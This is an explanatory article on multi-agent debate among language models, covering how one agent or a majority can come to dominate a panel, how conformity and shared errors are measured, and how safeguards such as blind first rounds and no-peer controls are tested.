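# Safeguards that keep AI agents' views independent when they deliberate as a group

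## What does it mean for one agent to dominate a group of AI models?

In multi-agent debate, several AI models answer the same question. They are large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each one answers, reads the others' answers and can revise its own, and then a voting rule or a further model turns the answers into one. An *agent* is one instance of a language model in such a group, with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. A *panel* is the group of agents that answer the same question. The agents can run on different models, but they usually share one. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that 81.5% of the designs used a single model for every agent in a debate.

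Group deliberation is appealing because one agent may catch another's mistake. But because the agents read each other's responses, they can also end up agreeing simply because they all adopted one member's view. A user who sees only that all three agents agree cannot tell whether they corrected a mistake or followed one agent.

### How a debate runs

Many designs go back to a procedure that Du and colleagues proposed in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used it with panels of three agents, and their version runs like this:

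1. Every agent gets the question and writes an answer with its reasoning. No agent can see another's response yet.
2. The program that runs the debate passes each agent the responses of the others.
3. Each agent reads them next to its own previous response and writes a new one. The prompt tells it to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", to examine its own solution and theirs, and to give an updated answer.
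4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds (two, in this case).
5. The program counts the final answers and the majority wins.

Step 1 is a *blind first round*, and each pass through step 3 is a *revision round*. The prompt contains a request for an update but no guidance on when an agent should keep its previous answer. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often changed right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' responses, though the study used small models from 2023 and 2024.

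The *aggregator* turns the panel's answers into a final answer. It can be a rule, such as a majority vote, or an agent. In the review by Motger and colleagues, the panel decided collectively in 52.3% of designs. In another 39.1%, a designated agent, often called a judge or moderator, read the debate and made the decision, sometimes by writing its own synthesis.

Timing varies too. The procedure above is *simultaneous*, meaning that in each round all the agents answer at once, from the same information. In *sequential* deliberation they take turns, and each agent sees what earlier speakers said. This changes how much independent opinion the panel contains. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran sequential debates with three agents and four rounds, for a total of twelve messages. Only the first message was independent, because every later speaker had already read at least one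 other message. A simultaneous debate of the same size starts with three independent messages. In the review, 47.0% of the designs were simultaneous and 42.4% were sequential, and most of the rest alternated between the two. Motger and colleagues note that studies of sequential debate rarely control for speaking order.

### Why independence matters

The standard argument for asking several agents comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, and it assumes that the voters are competent (right more often than not) and independent (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

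Take three agents who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, which is better than any of its members. Copying eats into that gain quickly:

| Panel (each agent right 70% of the time) | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three independent agents | 78.4% |
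| Three agents, one of which copies another | 70% |
| Three agents, two of which copy the third | 70% |
| Five independent agents | 83.7% |
| Five agents, one of which copies another | 78.4% |
| Five agents, two of which copy the same third agent | 70% |

If one agent in a panel of three copies another, the panel loses the whole benefit of voting as a group, because those two agents form a majority and the third agent's vote can never matter. In a panel of five, the same happens when two agents copy a third.

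Discussion can still help by making the individual agents more accurate, an effect the theorem doesn't address. But if discussion leaves three such agents always in agreement, their shared answer has to be right more than 78.4% of the time to beat a vote without discussion. Real agents aren't fully independent even before they talk, because different models tend to be wrong on the same questions.

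Psychologists studied the human version of this problem long before language models existed. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, placed 123 male college students, one at a time, in groups whose other members were secretly following his instructions. Group members said aloud, in seating order, which of three lines matched a fourth, and the student answered second to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, everyone else named the same wrong line, and the students gave wrong answers on those trials 36.8% of the time. Among 37 students who wrote their judgments down privately, the rate was below 1%. About a quarter of the students in the groups never went along with the others, and Asch stressed that most answers stayed correct, although the experiment is often remembered as showing that people give in to a group.

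Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, removed the social pressure almost entirely. They seated 144 participants in isolated cubicles, in sessions of twelve, and paid them for accurate estimates of things like the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Everyone estimated each quantity five times. Depending on the condition, participants saw between rounds the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. Their analysis uses an identity about squared errors:

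collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is how far the group's mean lies from the truth, and diversity is how widely the members' estimates scatter around that mean. Seeing other people's estimates cut diversity sharply but did not significantly reduce the collective error. The identity then implies that the typical participant got closer to the truth while the group as a whole gained little or nothing. Participants still became more confident. A panel's consensus is therefore hard to interpret from outside, because agreement and confidence can both rise without the group becoming more accurate.

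### Dominance and its lookalikes

*Dominance* means that one agent's initial view decides the panel's answer more often than its accuracy or evidence warrants. It is easier to measure how often an agent's view decides the answer than how often it should. Xu and colleagues asked each model every question alone before any debate. They then counted how often each side prevailed on the questions where a stronger model disagreed with a pair of weaker ones and the debate ended with one side's answer (around 45% of all questions).

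The number of disagreements an agent wins measures its influence, which can be deserved. Suppose an agent prevails in 80 out of 100 disagreements. The panel did well to follow it if it was right in all 80, but if it was right in only 50 of the 100, the panel adopted its wrong answer at least 30 times.

Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, give the same idea a more general form. They model the panel's final belief as a weighted average of the agents' opening beliefs,

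final belief = π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + … + πₙsₙ

where sⱼ is the probability that agent j initially gave to each possible answer, and the weights π add up to one. In their experiments the weights changed from question to question and tended to pile up on one agent or a few, mainly on those that were more confident than their peers. This is no defect in itself. The panel beats its best single member when two gains together outweigh one cost. The first gain comes from different agents being best at different questions, and the second from averaging beliefs that differ. The cost, which they call routing regret, is the extra error from putting weight on agents other than the most competent one for the question at hand. So a panel that follows its most confident member does well as long as confidence tracks competence, and badly when an agent is sure of itself and wrong.

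A final vote reveals very little of this. Suppose that agents A, B and C have to say why a website went down, and all three finish on "expired certificate". At least four histories fit:

- In a case of dominance, B and C first answered "full disk". A answered "expired certificate" with great assurance and no evidence, and both of them switched.
- With justified persuasion, B and C again began with "full disk", but A quoted a log entry in which the certificate lapsed at the minute of the crash, and they switched because of the entry.
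- Under majority pressure, A and B had each arrived at "expired certificate" alone. C had a decent reason for "full disk" and dropped it on finding itself one against two.
- If the error was shared from the start, all three answered "expired certificate" in the first round because their training data contained the same outdated troubleshooting guide. The disk was full. Nobody influenced anybody.

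A record of the first answers is enough to identify the last two histories, but not to distinguish dominance from justified persuasion, since both start with one agent disagreeing with the other two and end with the same answer. To tell those apart, one has to look at what A offered as evidence and check whether the log entry exists.

Justified persuasion deserves some weight, because a safeguard that stops agents from deferring to anyone will stop them from deferring to the one that is right. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) compared what groups agreed on after discussion with the average of their own three opening answers, and discussion lowered the error in all four domains it covered. (That paper uses "expert dominance" for something else, namely one member being systematically better than the rest while the others' errors are correlated. This held in three of the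 four domains, and the best model was not the same one throughout, so nobody could have known in advance whom to follow.)

Majority pressure comes from the number of agents on one side, regardless of which agents they are. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a final decision after reading responses from five peers, some of which had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models held up against one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three. An agent can also go along with a majority without adopting its view. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents the same question again and told them that nobody would see the answer. They counted dissent as withheld when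 an agent disagreed with the majority in private but stated the majority's answer in the discussion.

Dominance by one agent can be hard to distinguish from majority pressure, especially when agents debate in sequence. If A speaks first and B copies A, then C sees an apparent majority of two that reflects only A's opinion.

Agents can share an error without influencing one another. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) treats shared error separately from what it calls the tyranny of the majority, in which many similar answers drown out dissenting answers and the question itself. In the paper's mathematical model, the more agents start with the same misconception, the less likely the debate is to end on the right answer. Estornell and Liu add that using more models is unlikely to help, because models learn from much the same data.

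### Routes to influence, and the safeguard for each

Of the ways one agent can come to dominate a group, speaking first is the one whose effect has been best isolated. Xu and colleagues changed only the order of speakers, keeping the models and questions fixed. Across ten pairings of a stronger model with a weaker one, the stronger agent had much less influence when it spoke after two weaker agents, and the panel was also less accurate. A blind first round guards against this order effect by making every agent commit to an answer before it can read anyone else's.

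An agent may also gain influence when the reader recognises it, either as a well-known model or as the reader's own earlier self. Anonymisation removes the labels that show who wrote what, but it cannot remove every clue to the author's identity. Ko and colleagues gave their misleading peers no titles, yet more capable models still reduced the decision-maker's accuracy more.

Writing the summary also gives an agent power over the group. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes a common design in which an extra model condenses each round and the program adds that summary to every debater's history, so one agent's choice of what to keep shapes what the others write next. Rotating the roles, so that no agent always proposes first or always aggregates, is meant to spread that power.

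Finally, an agent can prevail by arguing persistently or at length. When Xu and colleagues prompted agents to be less agreeable, and so more inclined to resist other views, influence shifted towards those agents. When Ko and colleagues let a single misleading peer extend its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, the decision-maker's accuracy fell. Delphi-style iteration, a method from human forecasting, replaces open argument with repeated private answers and anonymous, summarised feedback between rounds. This gives agents less opportunity to sway the group through stubbornness or length.

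Mixing models from different developers addresses errors that the agents share before the debate begins, which hiding names or rotating roles cannot fix.

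## How can anyone tell that a group has lost its independence?

Most evaluations of multi-agent debate report how often the final answer was right, and some also report how often the agents agreed. As with the website failure, neither figure shows how the panel reached its answer. To detect dominance, evaluators also need the agents' first answers and usually a second run in which the agents see nothing from their peers.

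In the following invented example, agents A, B and C answer five multiple-choice questions with options 1 to 4. They first answer alone, then answer again after reading one another's answers.

| Question | Right option | First answers (A, B, C) | Final answers (A, B, C) | Who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | nobody |
| 2 | 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | C |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | B |
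| 4 | 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | A |
| 5 | 2 | 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | C |

The majority is right on four of the five questions before the discussion, and on the same four afterwards. No agent leads, since each gives way at least once to the other two. But suppose that A had started with the panel's five final answers, and that B and C had started with different ones and copied A every time. The final answers, accuracy and agreement would all be the same.

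### What the common measures count

Studies of debate use several measures that compare the first answers with the final ones. Applied to the example, they give:

| Measure | Formula | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accuracy | questions with a right majority ÷ all questions | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Unanimity | questions on which all agents agree ÷ all questions | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| Rate of answer changes | changed answers ÷ all answers | – | 4/15 |
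| Share of changes toward the majority | changes to the answer most peers gave ÷ changes where the peers had a majority | – | 4/4 |
| Unanimous wrong answers | questions on which all agents give the same wrong answer ÷ all questions | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| Effective number of independent voters | k / (1 + (k − 1)r) | 2.25 | 1 |

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied a panel of seven models that judged whether pieces of code were correct. When a judge changed its verdict after one round of debate, Shu checked whether the new verdict matched the one most of its six peers had given. Excluding ties among the peers, 260 of 270 changes (96.3%) did. A high share doesn't by itself show that the judges lost their independence, because if the majority is usually right, most corrections will also go toward it.

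Unanimous wrong answers are more worrying than split ones, because disagreement is often the only warning a user gets. On the 291 pieces of code that Shu could follow through three rounds of debate, the panel's wrong verdicts fell slightly, from 24 to 22, but the number that were unanimous rose from 8 to 22. By the end, none of the errors came with a split vote that could warn the user.

### The effective number of independent voters

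The last measure in the table expresses a panel of k agents as an equivalent number of agents with unrelated errors. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) take it from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it to correct for samples whose members resemble one another.

The derivation is short. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every agent's score has variance v and that every pair of agents has correlation r. The average of the k scores then has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r). The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

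n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of k agents is equivalent to k independent agents when r = 0 and to only one when r = 1. As k grows, the equivalent number of independent agents, n, approaches 1/r, so adding more agents of the same kind soon stops helping.

Before the discussion in the example, each agent answers three of the five questions correctly, and any two agents are both right on two questions. That makes r = (0.4 − 0.6²) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 1/6, and n = 3 / (1 + 2/6) = 2.25. After the discussion, all three agents are right or wrong together, so r = 1 and n = 1.

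*Who Convinced Whom?*, a debate study by Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), uses the same formula, which for three agents is 3/(1 + 2ρ), and differs only in how it estimates the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) averages the correlation over all pairs of models. *Who Convinced Whom?* uses a one-way intraclass correlation, which treats the agents as interchangeable, a reasonable choice when they are copies of one model. On the five questions above, the usual estimator of that correlation gives 0.25 instead of 0.17, which means 2.0 voters instead of 2.25. That gap comes from having only five questions, and it would vanish with many more of the same kind.

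Bertalanič and Fortuna also use "effective team size" to mean 2 to the power of H, where H is the entropy of the agents' answers in bits. This measures how varied the answers are, whether right or wrong. The first answers to question 5 (4, 4 and 1) score about 1.9, even though all three are wrong. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version of the measure.

A low effective number of voters doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other. Kohli had nine models from seven families classify pairs of sentences, each working separately. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Questions that were hard for every model explained little of this correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.060.

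The correlation has to be measured between the agents' errors, because two agents that are always right will always cast the same vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that an accurate model's repeated accept-or-reject judgments look heavily correlated when items that deserve acceptance are mixed with items that don't. The effective number also doesn't measure how often the agents are right. In the example, it falls to 1 while each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

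### Finding out who led

Unlike these figures, the influence measure of Xu and colleagues and the weights of Bause and colleagues identify a leader, but on ordinary questions neither can separate influence from competence.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, avoided this problem by using a task with no right answer. Their group had 24 agents, eight each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each model had a different meaningless five-letter label, and each agent started with only its model's label in memory. At each step, one randomly chosen agent picked a label and another randomly chosen agent added it to its memory, until the group settled on one label.

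In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. In a two-model version with Claude models, the larger one won 81% of the trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the three models came from different families but had similar sizes, their shares of the wins were 39%, 36% and 25%, fairly close to an even split. The labels were random strings, so the stronger model's label was no better than the others. This is good evidence that some influence has nothing to do with being right. It is less clear how much of that influence carries over to questions where agents can give reasons.

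### Debate compared with thinking again alone

Batra and colleagues combined several of these measures in one experiment. They assembled 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, have none, so a change of answer shows influence but can't be scored as right or wrong.

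Three copies of the same model answered each question alone and then debated it for three rounds, with all three revising their answers at the same time in each round. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small models that anyone can download. In a control called *reflection*, the agents went through the same rounds with the same prompts, but without the other agents' responses.

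The researchers took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, replayed each one to the point where the agent had read its prompt but written nothing, and forced it to pick an option. On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced pick matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4% of the changes made in debate and 22.3% of those made in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma. On Qwen, the gap between debate and reflection remained when the researchers inserted neutral filler text before the forced pick, but nearly closed when they inserted the model's reasoning about a different question.

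The explanation an agent writes after switching its answer is often a poor guide to why it switched. The agent may still have taken in its peers' arguments while reading them. In a separate test on Qwen, the peers' reasoning without the final-answer line moved the agent about twice as much as the answer alone did, though reasoning often gives the answer away. An agent that decides before writing its explanation may have deferred to its peers or been persuaded for good reasons.

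**Who the peer appears to be.** Another test measured the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own previous one. The prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing a poor record to a strong one multiplied the odds by about 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Changing the member of the public to a professor multiplied them by about 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. Agents were less swayed by a professor with a poor record than by a peer with no description. The researchers had made up the records, so falsely claiming to be reliable would be an effective way to gain influence, at least with these models.

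Presenting a peer's text as the agent's own earlier response also raised the odds that the agent would choose the answer in that text, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

**What happens to the group.** Debate made the panels slightly more accurate and a good deal more uniform:

| Outcome | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
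| Accuracy, debate minus a vote over the first answers (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (may be zero) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective voters after three rounds, debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective voters after three rounds, reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

The accuracy gains cover only questions where the program could read every agent's answer. Including the other questions inflates the gain to about three points, because unreadable answers count as wrong and were most common in the first round.

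When the majority's first answer was wrong, debating agents running on Qwen and Llama all ended up giving that answer 76% of the time. Agents that reflected alone all did so 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama.

The researchers also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Of the groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the end of the debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. On these initially contested questions, three debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and three reflecting agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10. The contrast is larger here than in the table partly because this analysis excludes questions on which all three agents agreed from the start. Across all questions, even reflecting agents were worth fewer than two voters because copies of one model share so many errors. Debate then removed most of the remaining independence. The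 study covers only small models and one debate format, so the effects may differ in size for stronger models or mixed panels.

### Sorting answer changes by cause

Reflection in that experiment was a group-level comparison. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, applied the same idea to individual answers. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that spans many academic subjects. For 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its original answer. In one it simply reconsidered, in another it saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question, which fall into five groups:

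| Group | What the agent did | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | Changed its answer with no peers in view | 1,923 (37.0%) |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer alone, but switched to a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 (18.5%) |
| Adoption through reasoning | Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but switched to a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 (9.4%) |
| Other | Changed in some other way, for example to an answer no peer had given | 143 (2.8%) |
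| Stable | Never changed | 1,687 (32.4%) |

The strict-conformity rate, which counts only agents that held firm when alone, was 29.3% (960 / (5,200 − 1,923)). In the condition with peers' answers, 46.9% of answers changed, and someone who looked only at that condition might have blamed the peers for all of those changes.

Conformity in this sense is not always harmful. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Part of the problem was that nearly half of the agents that started out wrong and kept their answer when alone had no peer with the right answer to copy.

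For the panel, the gains and losses from debate cancelled out. The majority was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions at first, on 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and also on 77.35% after they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, and it used 57% more text.

The sorting relies on a single attempt per condition, which is a weakness because models don't always give the same answer twice. On a separate set of 198 science questions, Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question three times in an identical way, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. Some of the agents in the strict-conformity group would probably have switched without any peers if asked once more. The rate of switching when reconsidering alone also varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash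 changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

### Why a test of a safeguard needs a no-peer control

In a *no-peer control*, agents reconsider their answers as often as they would in a debate, but without seeing anyone else's. This separates the effect of another attempt from the effect of seeing peers' answers, since a round of debate gives agents both. Shu found that reconsidering alone raised unanimity 79.6% as much as a full round of debate did. Without the control, an evaluator would have attributed the entire rise to the exchange of views.

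Bertalanič and Fortuna found the same problem with accuracy. A small Qwen model started at about 10% accuracy on a set of hard arithmetic word problems. Debate added 16.4 points, but reconsidering alone added 18.2. They also ran a placebo that replaced the peers' responses with length-matched answers to unrelated questions. Thirty agents held about six effectively different answers under the placebo and about as many when reconsidering alone, but only 1.8 in debate. So the peers' answers reduced diversity, while the gain in accuracy came from trying again.

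The size of a safeguard's effect also depends on this baseline, the rate at which agents change their answers with no peers in view. Suppose agents change 37% of their answers with no peers in view, 47% in an ordinary debate, and 42% when the program hides who wrote what. Peers account for ten points of the 47, and the safeguard removes half of that, though it reduces the total share of changed answers by only about a tenth.

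The control has to match the debate closely, including its wording. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to "answer this question again", it changed 8.8% of its answers, but when they asked it to "reconsider", it changed 16.7%. Subtracting the control's rate of change from the debate's can also fail to reveal peer influence. Qwen3-Plus changed its answer less often after seeing its peers' answers (47.8%) than when reconsidering alone, presumably because the peers steadied it. In a case like that, only comparing the same agent's answers to the same question with and without peers can identify the switches that peers caused.

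### What would count as evidence that a safeguard works

A good test would record every agent's private first answers, then run the panel three ways on the same questions: with the safeguard, without it, and with no peers. The following results would be convincing together:

- Agents that start out wrong win fewer of their disagreements with agents that start out right. A fall in one agent's overall influence isn't enough.
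- Agents still adopt right answers from their peers about as often as before. This means counting subversion and correction separately.
- Unanimous wrong answers become rarer than in ordinary debate, and the effective number of voters moves back toward its level in the no-peer run.
- The panel is at least as accurate as a majority vote over the first answers, which costs less than any debate.

The second condition is easy to fail. Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged independence on the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to follow a peer. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1. Accuracy did not detectably improve, even though the prompt would have looked successful if they had measured only conformity.

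## Does having every agent answer alone first keep their views independent?

A blind first round keeps only that round's answers independent. Once agents see each other's answers, they can start copying. Shu's seven code judges went from disagreeing on most cases to agreeing on nearly all of them after one revision round. The first answers are still useful because an operator can count them as votes, use them to find doubtful cases, and compare them with the panel's later answers.

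### What a blind round requires

Information can leak from one agent to another in several ways, so a round is blind only under these conditions:

- Each agent has a conversation of its own. When one model plays three experts in a single conversation, it has the first expert's answer in front of it when it writes the second's.
- Every agent starts from the question, without another agent's draft to improve.
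- The prompt contains no earlier verdicts, such as a previous reviewer's score or a running count of votes.
- The program stores every answer before it releases any of them, and no agent can change a stored answer.

The agents don't have to run at the same time. They can answer hours apart, as long as nothing passes between them.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that review entries in a shared knowledge base, offers two ways to meet the last condition. The simpler way is for the program that runs the conversation to withhold all votes until the deadline. The other is a commit-reveal scheme, in which each reviewer first publishes a hash of its vote, a short code that anyone can later check against the vote, and reveals the vote only when all the hashes are in. If there are only two possible votes, the reviewer has to add a random string before hashing, or others could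 hash both options and compare. The scheme is useful mainly when the agents belong to organisations that don't trust whoever runs the program. Reviewers in this protocol vote after a discussion, so hiding the votes stops them from copying each other's votes, but the votes are still not their first answers.

Answering alone doesn't remove errors the agents already share, like those of Kohli's nine models, and the prompt can add more. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiment, every agent received the same search results along with some documents of its own, so a mistake in the shared results could have misled them all.

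### When everyone works from one draft

In many sequential designs, the first agent writes a solution and the others can either improve it or propose their own. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents usually chose to improve the first solution. On the MMLU benchmark, 59.5% of the discussions that required unanimity ended in the first round, but the panel's answers under that rule were correct only 54% of the time.

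One of their transcripts shows how this can go wrong. The agents were asked what provides critical support for drug discovery and the availability of economic resources. The accompanying text mentioned medicinal resources, not economic ones, so the right response was that the text didn't contain the answer. The first agent, in the role of an economist, ignored the question and proposed a public-private partnership to search for drugs in nature. The other two, an ethnobotanist and a biologist, endorsed the partnership and suggested additions. After three rounds, no agent had pointed out the mismatch, and the panel answered "biodiversity".

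To prevent this, Kaesberg and colleagues proposed All-Agents Drafting, in which every agent writes its own solution before the discussion starts. They tested it with three agents running on Meta's Llama 3 and 330 questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning that the question doesn't spell out. They also tried three other ways of making answers more varied:

| Design | Mean accuracy | Similarity of final answers (1 = identical) |
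|---|---|---|
| One agent drafts, the others respond | 58.3% | 0.888 |
| All-Agents Drafting | 62.8% | 0.870 |
| Collective Improvement: all draft, then see only the previous round's solutions | 65.7% | 0.845 |
| Agents get a prompt to be more critical | 59.4% | 0.843 |
| Agents share reasoning but not solutions | 51.9% | 0.916 |

The paper reports a 3.3-point gain from All-Agents Drafting, but its own averages differ by 4.5 points. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), a thesis that reports the same experiment, also gives 4.5. The gain was largest when agents decided by each voting for one solution or ranking them all. There was no real gain when they could approve several solutions or when a majority only had to agree in turn.

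How the effect varies by task is unknown. *Voting or Consensus?* compares decision rules on six sets of questions, but it tests drafting only on StrategyQA, where discussion had helped most. The result for Collective Improvement is harder to compare with the others because that design works only when the panel votes.

More varied answers alone may not make a panel more accurate. The critical prompt made answers as varied as Collective Improvement did, but accuracy rose by only about one point. The experiment also didn't include a vote over three separate drafts with no discussion, so we can't tell whether the discussion went better or the panel just had more solutions to choose from. The researchers didn't count how often the first agent's view prevailed, so the lower similarity is only indirect evidence that drafting reduces dominance.

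### Earlier scores and running counts

Agents can lose their independence without reading anyone's argument. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, the researchers added that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score it had received before. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it didn't indicate the text's quality.

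Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score and the attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by an average of 0.71 points, and the share of responses it gave a passing score fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Two Llama models' scores hardly changed. The attempt number, rather than the earlier score, may explain part of the drop.

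A second test used compliance-system messages that people had sorted into three categories. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for 219 messages that an older classifier had got right, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without seeing a label, it switched to the wrong label when shown it on 17 (10.2%). On another 222 messages, which the older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right category 21.6% of the time without seeing a label and 11.3% of the time when it saw the classifier's label.

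Telling the model to disregard earlier verdicts removed the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. On a separate scoring task, the same kind of warning didn't reduce the drop, and asking for step-by-step analysis made it larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving such information out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows. Their judges worked alone, but if every agent on a panel is given the same earlier score, most of them may shift in the same direction. Their agreement will then look independent because they never saw one another's answers.

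A running count of other agents' choices does more damage, because every choice it influences adds to the count. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment on music downloads. Agents took turns looking at the titles of 48 new songs, picking four, reading their lyrics and deciding which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one population of 1,440 agents that couldn't see the others' choices and sixteen populations of 720 agents that saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In eight of the sixteen, the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

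They measured how unequally the recommendations fell with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same share and close to 1 when a single song gets everything:

| Populations | No counts | Counts, random order | Counts, most popular first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

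Separate populations of the same model ended up with different favourites, which suggests that the counts weren't simply helping agents find better songs. When the most popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the later results better than the songs' popularity when agents saw no counts. This was true for all 13 models. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the correlation with later results was 0.998 for the early choices and 0.118 for popularity without counts.

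In the original experiment with people, later choices moved back toward the independent ranking in 15 of 16 populations. The models' later choices did this much less consistently, though the two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison. Hashemi and colleagues used one model per population and a question of taste with no right answer, so they measured departures from independent choice rather than mistakes. Their populations were also far larger than a typical panel of agents. Still, the design resembles any system that lets agents see the vote so far, and a blind round would remove that feedback.

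### What happens when the agents see the first answers

The most detailed evidence on what follows a blind round comes from Shu. Seven judge models, each from a different provider, assessed 600 pieces of code written by seven other models. Shu ran a full set of tests on each piece to determine whether it was correct. The judges completed a blind round and then three revision rounds. In each revision round, every judge saw the other six judges' verdicts from the previous round, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged the same code again. The other judges' responses were unnamed and in random order.

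This panel therefore combined a blind first round with anonymisation and a mix of developers. On the 291 pieces of code that could be followed through all four rounds, it went like this:

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Verdicts decided by one vote | Judges' verdicts that changed | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| First revision | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
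| Second revision | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third revision | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

About 93% of the rise in unanimity happened in the first revision round, so stopping the discussion after that round would have preserved very little disagreement.

After seeing their peers' verdicts, some judges changed their own far more often than others. On code that Shu could compare across conditions, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. A blind vote counts both judges equally, but after a revision round, judges that rarely change their verdicts may have more influence on the result, whether or not they are more often right.

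**Why the judges converged.** Shu reran the first revision with different information in the prompt, always starting from the same blind verdicts. On 280 pieces of code with usable verdicts in every condition, the results were:

| What the judges saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the full-debate rise |
|---|---|---|
| (Blind verdicts, for comparison) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2% | 69.0% |
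| Nothing from peers, only a request for a careful second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

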